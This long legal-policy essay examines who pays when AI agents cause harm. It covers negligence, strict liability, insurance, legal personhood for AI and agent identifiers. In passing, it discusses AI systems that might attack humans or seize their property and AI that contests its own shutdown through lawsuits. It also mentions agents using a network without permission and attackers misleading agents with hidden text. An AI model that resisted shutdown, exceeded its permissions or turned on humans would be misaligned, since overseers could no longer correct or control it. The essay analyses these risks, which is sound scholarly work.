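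An abandoned agent still needs computers to run on. Ayres and Balkin argue that whoever hosts an AI program for others can be liable if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. A hosting company that ignored repeated warnings about the agent could therefore be liable, but one that had no reason to suspect a problem probably would not be, so the first victim would usually recover nothing. Rajagopalan proposes a registration scheme to address this problem before harm occurs, which a later section examines.

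### Who pays for the supplier's database?

The purchasing agent falls into the second category because the shop and both developers are known. Suppose the repairs cost $100,000 and everyone is in California.

The supplier should first check its contract with the shop. If the ordering system's terms of use require customers to pay for damage done through their accounts, the supplier may not need to prove carelessness.

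Without such a term, the supplier's best option is probably a negligence claim against the shop. The supplier would look for evidence that the shop gave the agent unnecessary permissions, ignored earlier errors or switched off a safeguard. Because American negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, the supplier may also have to show that corrupted data counts as damaged property, and courts disagree on whether it does.

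The supplier could next sue the firm that built the agent, arguing that it should have blocked changes to other companies' records by default. A claim against the firm that trained the model is harder to win, because that firm sold a general-purpose component and did not decide which tools to connect to it. The supplier would need evidence that the firm knew of a flaw and failed to fix or disclose it.

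The defendants will reply that the supplier was careless too, since it let a customer's ordering account change its database. If a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the shop, 20 percent to the firm that built the agent and 20 percent to the supplier, the supplier can recover 80,000 dollars. For financial losses, California generally lets a claimant collect the full amount from any liable defendant, so the supplier could demand all 80,000 from the shop, and the shop could then seek a share from the developer. If the jury finds that neither the shop nor the developers were careless, and that the agent was not a defective product, the supplier gets nothing, even under AB 316.

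The supplier could not claim under the EU's new directive either, because it is a company and because it used the data for business. Each fact alone would rule out a claim. It would need a contract or a national negligence rule, without the presumption of causation that the AI Liability Directive might have provided.

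## Would strict liability or compulsory insurance work better?

Under existing law, if the shop and both developers took reasonable care and the agent was not defective, the supplier has to pay for its own database. Strict liability would let it recover without proving that anyone was careless. Compulsory insurance addresses a different problem, which is that the firm that owes the money may be unable to pay. Insurance also depends on liability, because a firm that owes victims nothing has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance without liability probably would not make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

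### Care, activity and proof

Economists judge a liability rule by the combined cost of precautions and the harm that still happens. Herbosch (2025) applies this test to AI in *Liability for AI Agents*. A good rule puts the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, since that party will then weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a firm runs an AI agent that has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss. For $10,000 a year, the firm can add a check that blocks dangerous commands and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls from $20,000 a year to $5,000. The check saves $15,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so the firm should add it.

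If the firm can pay for any loss and courts judge care accurately, negligence and strict liability both lead it to add the check. Negligence would make the firm liable for leaving the check out, and strict liability gives it a reason to prevent losses because it pays for all of them.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they discourage the activity itself. Under negligence, a firm that adds the check has met its duty, and its victims bear the remaining 5,000 dollars of expected harm. If the agent earns 12,000 dollars a year, the firm will keep running it, even though the check and the remaining harm together cost 15,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the whole 15,000, so it would switch the agent off. This difference matters a great deal for AI agents because a firm can start a thousand copies in an afternoon, and a court deciding whether the firm ran them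 carefully will rarely consider whether it needed so many.

Strict liability also means that the victim does not have to prove carelessness, which often depends on logs and test records that the defendant holds. The victim still has to show that the agent caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) favors dividing responsibility according to how the human and the AI shared the planning, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of their interaction is unavailable.

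One drawback is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can reduce a careless victim's damages, as they do in negligence cases, but then they have to judge how careful the victim was.

### Who should be strictly liable?

The deployer is the easiest party for a victim to find, and it decides what the agent may do and how many copies to run. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor whom Herbosch cites, has proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms, based on an employer's liability for its staff.

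A small shop can only limit its agent's permissions and spending. It cannot retrain the model and may be unable to find out why the model took a particular action. Strict liability would make the shop pay for mistakes that it could avoid only by not using the agent. Herbosch opposes strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, and would instead expect more care from deployers who know more about the agent. Developers would then have a reason to explain their products' limits, since well-informed customers would bear more of the loss.

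A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers. According to *Acting with AI*, David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI, and Morgan (2023) would base liability on defects in the system. Herbosch favours strict liability for the developers of highly complex systems, such as autonomous vehicles, because even a careful customer cannot fully assess the risks of these systems. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability. The comparison fits an experimental model that might escape from a laboratory better than it fits a shopping agent.

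The main objection to making developers pay is that they do not control how customers use their products. One customer might let an agent read a catalogue, while another gives the same agent write access to a hospital's records. If the developer paid for all the damage, the second customer would have little reason to be careful, and the first would help pay for it through higher prices.

Strict liability could also discourage useful work. Herbosch gives the example of an AI tool for drug research, which may benefit future patients who never pay its developer. A developer that is liable for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may give up a project worth pursuing. Herbosch suggests that society could cover some of the loss through insurance schemes or subsidies. That seems fairer than leaving it with the people who were injured. The concern about discouraging useful work is weaker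 for a purchasing agent, because most of the benefit goes to the shop that pays for it.

Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract posted by the torts scholar Christopher Robinette, that strict liability would lead businesses to insure injuries that many victims have already insured, for example through health insurance. Businesses would pass the cost on in their prices, and people could end up worse off even if accidents became rarer, unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost of insurance. This objection is serious for physical injuries in places where most people have health insurance, but weaker for damage that victims' own policies rarely cover.

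A third option is to make the developer and the deployer jointly liable without fault. The supplier could then claim the whole loss from either one, and the two would divide it between themselves. This protects the supplier if one of them is bankrupt, but a developer with more bargaining power could use its contracts to push the cost back onto small shops. If the victim never chose to deal with the AI, Herbosch would make the developer strictly liable and the deployer liable only for breaching a duty of care. That division suits the purchasing agent, because a court can judge whether the shop set sensible permissions much more easily than whether someone trained the model carefully. However, Herbosch treats all the developers as a single firm, so it is unclear how the agent's builder and the model's trainer should share the loss.

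### A firm that cannot pay

Both rules work badly when the liable firm is "judgment-proof", meaning it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose the firm in the example has only 100,000 dollars and is strictly liable. The most it can lose is 100,000 dollars, so the check cuts its expected payments from 2,000 dollars a year to 500. It will not spend 10,000 dollars to save 1,500, even though the check would save victims and the firm together 15,000. If A is the amount the firm has at stake, the check is worth buying only when

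(0.02 − 0.005) × A > 10,000

so the firm would need about 667,000 dollars at stake. It will also run agents that it should not. Without the check, any agent that earns more than 2,000 dollars a year is profitable for the firm, although it causes 20,000 dollars in expected harm.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that adds the check escapes liability altogether. It saves the full 2 percent of A, so the check is worthwhile with only 500,000 dollars at stake. This advantage depends on courts recognising adequate care, and the firm with 100,000 dollars would still have too little reason to add the check, since it would save only 2,000.

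A wealthy firm can put itself in the same position by moving its AI agent into a separate company with little money. Making the agent liable could be even worse. Chesterman calls damages against an AI with legal personality "an empty formality" if it owns nothing, and would instead require financial security for potential harms.

### Insurance, capital and liability further up the chain

If the law required the firm to insure against the full 1,000,000-dollar loss, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payments would be 20,000 dollars a year without the check and 5,000 with it. Spending 10,000 dollars on the check would then save the firm 15,000 in premiums, so the firm would add it. The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it could never be made to pay.

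If the insurer cannot see whether the firm has added the check, the premium is the same either way, and the insured firm has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured firm that could lose its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a minimum capital requirement.

Insurers should be able to verify many precautions for AI agents, since spending limits, permissions and logs are ordinary software features. They will find it harder to predict how an agent will behave after its developer updates the model. Experience with car insurance is encouraging. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a US study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30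 percent safer after signing up.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and other researchers are more sceptical. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance. By Trout's account, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers sometimes cut their costs by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces a client's liability but increases the risk of harm. Trout replies that this tactic is less useful under strict liability, because nobody has to prove that a firm was careless, so the firm gains little by hiding it. A firm could still hide evidence that its agent caused the damage.

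A minimum capital rule puts more of the firm's own money at risk, so it can improve care even if nobody can observe the firm's precautions. But it also excludes small firms whose agents are worth running. An agent that earns 30,000 dollars a year is worth running even without the check, when its expected harm is 20,000 dollars. A rule requiring 1,000,000 dollars of capital would stop the firm with 100,000 dollars from using it, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the full potential loss. Financial responsibility laws usually let a firm combine insurance and assets to reach the required amount, which seems sensible for AI agents too. Someone must also make sure that the owner does not withdraw the capital later.

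Another remedy is to extend liability to a richer party. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if that party can control what the injurer does. A firm that runs purchasing agents for its customers has this control because it can block risky permissions, require proof of insurance and cut off careless customers. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download has much less control. A legislature could therefore make the firm running the service pay whatever the deployer cannot, without extending the same duty to everyone who supplied a component.

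Direct safety regulation works even when a firm has no assets, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require. California has so far relied more on disclosure. In September 2025 its governor signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that S.B. 53 does not focus on liability for harm, unlike S.B. 1047, an earlier version that the governor vetoed.

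### What insurers have done about AI agents

An insurance requirement is practical only if insurers sell the cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) described AI agents as a growing market for insurers, but many general insurers have since moved to limit their exposure.

Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text or images (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, from a business's general liability policy, and the other two are narrower. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, and that she expected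 insurers to start using them soon. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

Many other policies do not mention AI at all, which could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, as Trout notes, but the new exclusions can be unclear too. They apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. For example, if a warehouse worker follows a chatbot's bad advice and drops a crate on a visitor, it is unclear whether the injury arose out of AI.

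Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI risks in their policies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that companies including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, and that insurers were generally clarifying their cover instead of adding exclusions. But most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, and an AI agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. The shop's cyber policy might then not cover the 60,000-dollar order, since nobody was hacked, and its general policy might not either, since the order caused no injury or damage.

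Specialist insurers are trying to fill these gaps. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer cover for AI that performs badly, produces false information or infringes intellectual property. Start-ups such as Testudo and Vouch also compete in this market, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI. Harbor, a San Francisco company that raised 10 million dollars in 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring would let the insurer observe precautions directly, as Shavell's argument requires. But the 10 million dollars Harbor raised would cover only ten losses of the size in the example.

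Insurers also have few past claims to base premiums on. If legislatures required every deployer to buy full cover now, many small firms would probably face high prices or find no insurer. A requirement that applied only to agents that can cause large losses, and started with a modest minimum cover, would be easier to meet.

### When one model causes many losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do. Losses from AI agents may not be independent, because thousands of firms may rely on the same model. A faulty update could affect all their agents on the same day, and an attacker who misleads one agent with hidden text can try the same text on the rest.

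Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing $1 million. It expects five claims a year, so it charges each firm $5,000 and collects $5 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 12 claims in only about one year in 500. If all the firms' AI agents depend on one model and fail together, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 199 years out of 200 and owe $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion available instead of perhaps $12 million.

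Making the model's developer strictly liable would not spread this loss, because all 1,000 claims would fall on one company or its insurer. Some insurers are already discussing exclusions for events in which a single model causes losses at many organisations, according to a Verisk executive cited in Claims Journal. Insurers reacted similarly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when affordable terrorism insurance became scarce in the United States until the government intervened.

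Trout therefore proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes they cause, but not against routine accidents. One specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover all of these companies. The model is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Such an insurer could do a lot to improve safety, but with so few customers it could not spread the risk widely. Trout estimates that even the largest companies can buy no more than about 20 billion dollars of cover.

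Above that limit, a developer already stands to lose everything it owns, so it has no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster. Noema proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that revealed the danger, while the developer could still pay, but they would come too late if the first serious accident was the catastrophe.

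## Should an AI agent be a legal person in its own right?

Strict liability and compulsory insurance both require a human or company that can be made to pay. Some lawyers and AI researchers would instead make the AI agent a legal person, so that victims have someone to sue. Others would do so for the AI's sake, in case it has interests that deserve protection. Chesterman calls these the instrumental and inherent rationales for legal personality, and thinks neither is strong enough yet.

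The two reasons call for different parts of legal personhood, which is a set of rights and duties. A victim can collect damages from an AI only if the AI can be sued and has money. An AI that could suffer would need protection from suffering, even if it owned nothing and nobody could sue it.

### From Solum to "electronic persons"

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum examined both reasons in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum first imagined an AI serving as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not repay losses caused by its mismanagement, and Solum answered that it could carry insurance. Solum then imagined an AI claiming constitutional rights, such as freedom from forced labour. Solum thought there would be good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive science showed that its inner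 processes resembled those of a human mind.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was a "specific legal status for robots", which would make the most advanced ones "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman warns that a carmaker could then tell an injured pedestrian to seek compensation from the self-driving car itself.

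In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personhood. They wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit robots, because the human kind would give them human rights and the corporate kind would require humans to represent and direct them. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

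The letter's view of what machines can do is badly out of date, because AI agents now place orders and break into computer systems without anyone approving each step. Its argument about human rights was never strong, because a legislature can make something a legal person without giving it human rights, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. The letter's point that a company has humans behind it is harder to answer.

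### When nobody owns the agent

Electronic personhood would do little for the supplier in the purchasing example, which can already sue the shop, a defendant with more money than the agent. The case for personhood is stronger when there is nobody else to sue. Leibo and colleagues would give an ownerless agent some of a person's duties, much as courts treat ships. A court could seize the agent's operating money or "arrest" its software. The agent would also need what they call addressability, a stable name through which other people can reach and sanction it. An official register could supply the name, or the agent could prove its identity with a cryptographic key. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers has some money, and suing the agent may be a victim's only way to claim it.

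In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan argues that personhood alone would supply only "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A caption is the heading of a lawsuit, which names the parties. The victim could name the agent as the defendant, but nobody would have to receive the papers or answer questions, there might be no money to collect, and the agent could continue as before.

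Leibo and colleagues partly meet this objection, because their version includes money to seize and software to stop. But if a court can find the agent's account and the server it runs on, it can probably do both without making the agent a person. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against property that is not a legal person, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*. A statute that let victims bring similar claims against an ownerless agent's money would give them most of what personhood offers. If the court cannot find the account or the server, it cannot enforce a judgment against the agent, whether or not the agent is a person.

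*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal person, the "A-corp", for cases where a court cannot tell which of many agents caused the harm. The A-corp combines a fictional person with secure infrastructure that attributes the agents' acts to one stable entity, so agents can come and go as staff do in a company. Because an A-corp has human owners, it would not help the victim of an agent that nobody owns.

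### The Roman peculium

Roman law let enslaved people trade without making them legal persons. A master could set aside a fund, called a peculium, for a slave to do business with. The master still owned the fund, and creditors could sue the master for the slave's debts, but normally only up to the fund's value. Chesterman names Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo among the writers who see this as a model for AI. The shop could set aside 20,000 dollars for its purchasing agent, and sellers would know in advance the most they could collect. This would let the agent trade on a larger scale than the shop would otherwise risk, without anyone having to decide whether software deserves rights.

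Roman creditors could sometimes recover more than the fund held. A master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the deal or had put the slave in charge of a business. To limit such a manager's powers, the master had to post a notice where customers could read it. If courts copied these rules, the shop would probably owe the full 60,000 dollars, because it put the agent in charge of buying stock and the seller never saw the spending limit. Present contract law would lead to much the same result.

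The analogy works less well for the damaged database. When a slave damaged someone's property, the master could either pay for the damage or hand over the slave. A shop that handed over its AI agent would lose almost nothing, since it could start another copy the same day.

A legislature could create a digital peculium, a fund that caps what an AI agent's user owes, without giving the agent any legal status. The cap mainly benefits the user. Sellers dealing with the agent can check the size of the fund and refuse large orders, but the supplier never agreed to accept 20,000 dollars for its database.

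### Zucca's model of cheap legal persons

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled what would happen if AI persons also gave their owners limited liability (abstract in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Zucca treats personhood as a way to separate assets and limit liability, and examines when the people involved would still take enough care. Zucca assumes that creating an AI entity costs almost nothing and that many entities run on the same underlying AI model.

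Because AI agents are cheap to create, a firm can easily split its assets among many of them. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, and the law requires 10,000 dollars of capital for each. If one company holds all the agents, it has 1 million dollars and can pay for a 1 million dollar accident. If each agent is a separate legal person, the total capital is the same, but the victim can reach only 10,000 dollars of it. Putting five agents in each entity raises this to 50,000 dollars, but the victim still bears 95 percent of the loss. Zucca likewise finds that entities of a few units keep most of the liability shield.

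The shared model creates the other problem, because one defect can cause harm through all the entities at once. Suppose a defect has a 0.4 percent chance each year of causing 1 billion dollars of harm, and the firms using the model can pay for none of it. The developer could cut the chance to 0.1 percent with tests that cost 500,000 dollars a year. The tests would reduce expected harm by 3 million dollars a year, six times their cost. But Zucca finds that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

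Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators generally require someone on the selling side to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. In the example, a developer that bore 5 percent of the harm would save 150,000 dollars a year by running the tests, which is less than they cost, so it would skip them. It would run them if it bore about 17 percent. If the tests cost 2.5 million dollars, they would still be worthwhile, but the developer would run them only if it bore more than 83 percent. Zucca therefore concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that its customers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

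Capital rules may not fix this. European insurance regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A failure with a 0.4 percent chance falls below the remaining 0.5 percent, so a similar rule could require the developer to hold no capital against it and give the developer almost no reward for preventing it.

Zucca accepts that AI persons with limited liability could work if courts added together the liability of all entities under common control, developers paid for harm from defects in their models and held capital to cover it, and regulators judged capital rules partly by the incentives they create. The first condition requires knowing who controls each entity, which is often hard to discover even for ordinary companies. A legislature could also avoid much of the problem by creating AI persons without limited liability. An owner would then have to pay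 whatever the agent could not, and so would have little reason to want one.

### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them persons. They worry about agents that would obey their users even when told to commit crimes. A human employee may refuse an illegal order because of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent may have neither. They propose that developers design agents to refuse such orders, and that agents be treated as "legal actors", which are capable of breaking the law but have no rights. This fits the bundle theory, under which a few duties are not enough to make something a person.

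Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives a practical reason to think in these terms. In the paper's example, a start-up founder deploys three AI agents without supervising them. One collects data from websites that may forbid it, another borrows ideas from other inventors' patents, and the third produces glowing sales forecasts for investors. Each could do something that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law, whatever their formal status. Two American statutes, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, already refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done them, although the statutes regulate the developers.

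Duties of this kind could help the supplier. Vicarious liability requires that somebody has committed a wrong, and at present the purchasing agent cannot commit one. If the agent had a duty not to damage other people's records, a legislature could make the shop liable for a breach, as it would be for an employee's, without proof that anyone at the shop was careless. The legislature would still have to specify who is liable, because the agent has no money. The rules would also need to be clear enough for an agent to follow. A duty not to delete another company's records is fairly clear, but a duty to take reasonable care requires the agent to make a judgment that human lawyers often disagree about.

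### Property rights as a reason to cooperate

One ambitious argument for giving AI systems rights is that it would make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI companies to build systems that match human abilities and carry out long-term plans of their own. By default, these systems would pursue goals that humans do not share, and each side would have reason to fear the other. They think existing law makes this worse. They propose letting such systems make contracts and own property, so that the systems gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them.

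The reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose each side can either attack or keep the peace, with these invented payoffs (the AI's comes first):

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| AI attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking gives each side one point more than staying peaceful, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each, although mutual peace would have given them 2. If they can make contracts that courts enforce, and trade adds 2 points for each side while peace lasts, mutual peace gives each side 4 points, more than the 3 from a surprise attack. Peace is then stable once both sides expect it, but trade does not guarantee that they will expect it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack.

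The argument requires only that the AI have goals that need resources, not that it be conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that a judge could punish an AI person that broke the law by cutting off its access to computing power. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how an AI behaves, and says that today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

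The result depends on the payoffs. If a much stronger AI could gain 5 points by seizing what humans own, it would attack despite the trade. Property rights could make this happen sooner by letting the AI accumulate money, although AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without legal status. The promise also has to be believable. An AI gains little from owning property if its developer can delete it whenever a contract becomes inconvenient, so the right to contract may not work without some protection from deletion. None of this is a reason to make the shop's purchasing agent a legal person, since it has no long-term plans that conflict with the shop's.

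### Rights for the AI's own sake

If an AI could suffer, it might deserve protection even if protecting it did not benefit humans. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood of companies from the non-fictional personhood of humans, and sees a consensus forming that the reasons for AI personhood support the non-fictional kind. It reports that several official bodies have considered and rejected a company-style status for AI, and cites Katherine Forrest, a former US judge, who thinks courts might have to consider rights for an AI that showed evidence of sentience. "Consensus" is too strong a word, because many of the proposals above rest on practical reasons that do not depend on what an AI feels.

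Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against both kinds of personhood. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In their view, personhood of the human kind requires a consciousness that is unified, belongs to a subject who endures over time, and includes experiences that are strongly good or bad. They do not rule out conscious machines, but think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even a conscious AI would not meet these conditions, and that the newest systems are further from meeting them because they are swarm-like. If a thousand copies of one agent run for an hour and then stop, it is hard to say who would hold a right to life.

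This is a reasonable account of why human beings deserve rights, but the law does not use it to decide who has them. Humans become legal persons at birth without any test of consciousness. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, summarises the paper as showing that current AIs do not meet the legal definition of a person. A legislature could adopt Hoel and Aguirre's reasoning, but existing law does not settle the question.

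Hoel and Aguirre also argue that giving AI systems company-style rights leads to more rights, until the systems displace humans from power. The history of companies gives this some support. Legislatures created companies to do business, and in 2010 the US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that they also have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. A legislature that let AI agents own property could not be sure that judges would stop there. But the court treated companies as associations of citizens, and an AI agent with no humans behind it could not rely on that reasoning. Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping AI systems under the control of natural persons and making their decisions readable in court. They also recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

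In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) go further and argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They also fear that robot rights would let the companies that build the machines avoid accountability.

Pope Leo XIV made a similar case to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he says that machines are tools. They have no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He warns that giving them rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to face "a faceless entity". Hoel and Aguirre note that a 1250 commentary by an earlier pope, Innocent IV, is the traditional source of the idea of a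 fictional person, which explained how a monastery could hold rights. But a monastery has an abbot who can answer for it, so this idea does not undermine Leo's warning.

One common objection is that an AI with rights could go to court to stop people from switching it off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who have raised it. They reply that even if some future AI had a right to continued existence, US law would allow a mandatory off-switch, because courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety and could do the same for an AI. Permanently deleting an AI might violate its rights, but if its model and current state were stored, it could be suspended and then restarted if a review found that it was safe.

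This is a good legal answer, since the law already allows officials to quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. It is less reassuring in practice, because officials would have to justify each suspension and an AI with money could hire lawyers to contest it. An operator who fears such a dispute might also wait too long before using the switch.

### The US states that bar AI personhood

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 that would deny AI personhood, declare AI incapable of consciousness, or both. The paper describes near-identical wording and coordination across state lines. Four states have enacted bans.

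| State | Year | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | "[E]nvironmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" are on a list of things that "shall not be granted personhood". |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The state code's general definition of "person" excludes AI, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. |
| Utah | 2024 | "[A] governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The same rule covers land, plants, weather and nonhuman animals, among other things. |
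| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". |

AI was an afterthought in the first of these laws, Idaho's. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots (*Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's law is only about machines. Its first version also defined life and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species, but the Senate replaced those provisions with the present exclusion (Legilist, *SB 837*). The bill became law in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*).

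The differences in wording could matter. North Dakota and Tennessee define the word "person", so their legislatures could still impose duties on "AI agents" by name without calling them persons. Utah's ban, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), may reach further because it defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. Even a single duty arguably falls within that definition, although the bundle theory suggests that one duty is not enough for personhood. The ban also forbids officials to "recognize" an AI person. Chesterman expects that if one country made AI systems legal persons, others would probably recognise them, but a Utah court apparently could not.

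Oklahoma came close to a fifth ban. Its House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no step after the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 21 April. The sponsor, Maynard, wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents such as car crashes (Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). That is a sensible aim, but a ban on personhood does not make a company liable. California's AB 316 addresses the problem more directly by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

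Critics mostly object that the bans come too early. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) argues that the bans close the question permanently. That is overstated, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, although repeal can be difficult, as AI Frontiers notes. The objection is stronger against bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin that declare AI to be non-sentient, because a legislature's power to decide who may own property does not extend to deciding whether a machine feels anything.

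The bans change little for now, since AI agents were not already legal persons in those states. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI persons without the legislature. None of the four laws addresses whether an AI agent can run a company, so an agent in Tennessee might still act through a company, which is a legal person.

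## How would identifiers for AI agents work?

Rules that make someone pay for an AI agent's mistakes are of little use to a victim who cannot find out which agent made them or who was running it. An agent identifier, a unique string that refers to a particular AI agent or a running copy of one, could help. The current version of the idea comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an ID for every running copy of an AI system, meaning roughly one chat session with one user and one history.

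The ID consists of an identifier, which is a string, and attributes, which are facts attached to it, such as who developed the system, who runs it, which safety certificates it holds and what incidents it has been involved in. Aircraft tail numbers work similarly. All Boeing 747s have some information in common, but a tail number links to the maintenance and incident history of one particular plane.

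### Why a model name or an access key is not enough

Any program can send the name of a well-known model with its requests. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030 in which several companies' agents improve a family's internet connection by using a defence contractor's network without permission. One of the agents calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody admits to running it.

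A website could ask for better evidence, such as a hash of the model, which changes if anyone alters the file. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a hash only groups agents from the same release. The shop's purchasing agent and a thief's agent might have the same hash.

An access key shows which customer's account a program is using, but two copies working under one account look identical. Each key also works with only one service. If the supplier cancels the shop's key after the damage to its database, the same agent can carry on at another supplier, which issued a different key and cannot link it to the cancelled one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says that an agent's identity is often just a client ID, a label for the connecting software that reveals very little about the agent.

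### An identifier for the purchasing agent

Suppose the firm that built the purchasing agent also runs it for the shop on its own servers. Under the proposal by Chan and colleagues, that firm would issue the ID. They leave the choice of technology open, but with ordinary digital signatures the process could work like this:

1. Issue: When the shop starts the agent, the builder's system creates an identifier such as "stockbuyer-4.2:7f3a91". The first half refers to the product version and the second half to this running copy. The builder adds the attributes, including the shop's name and a link to past incidents, and signs the whole record. It also gives the copy a secret key and puts the matching public key in the record.
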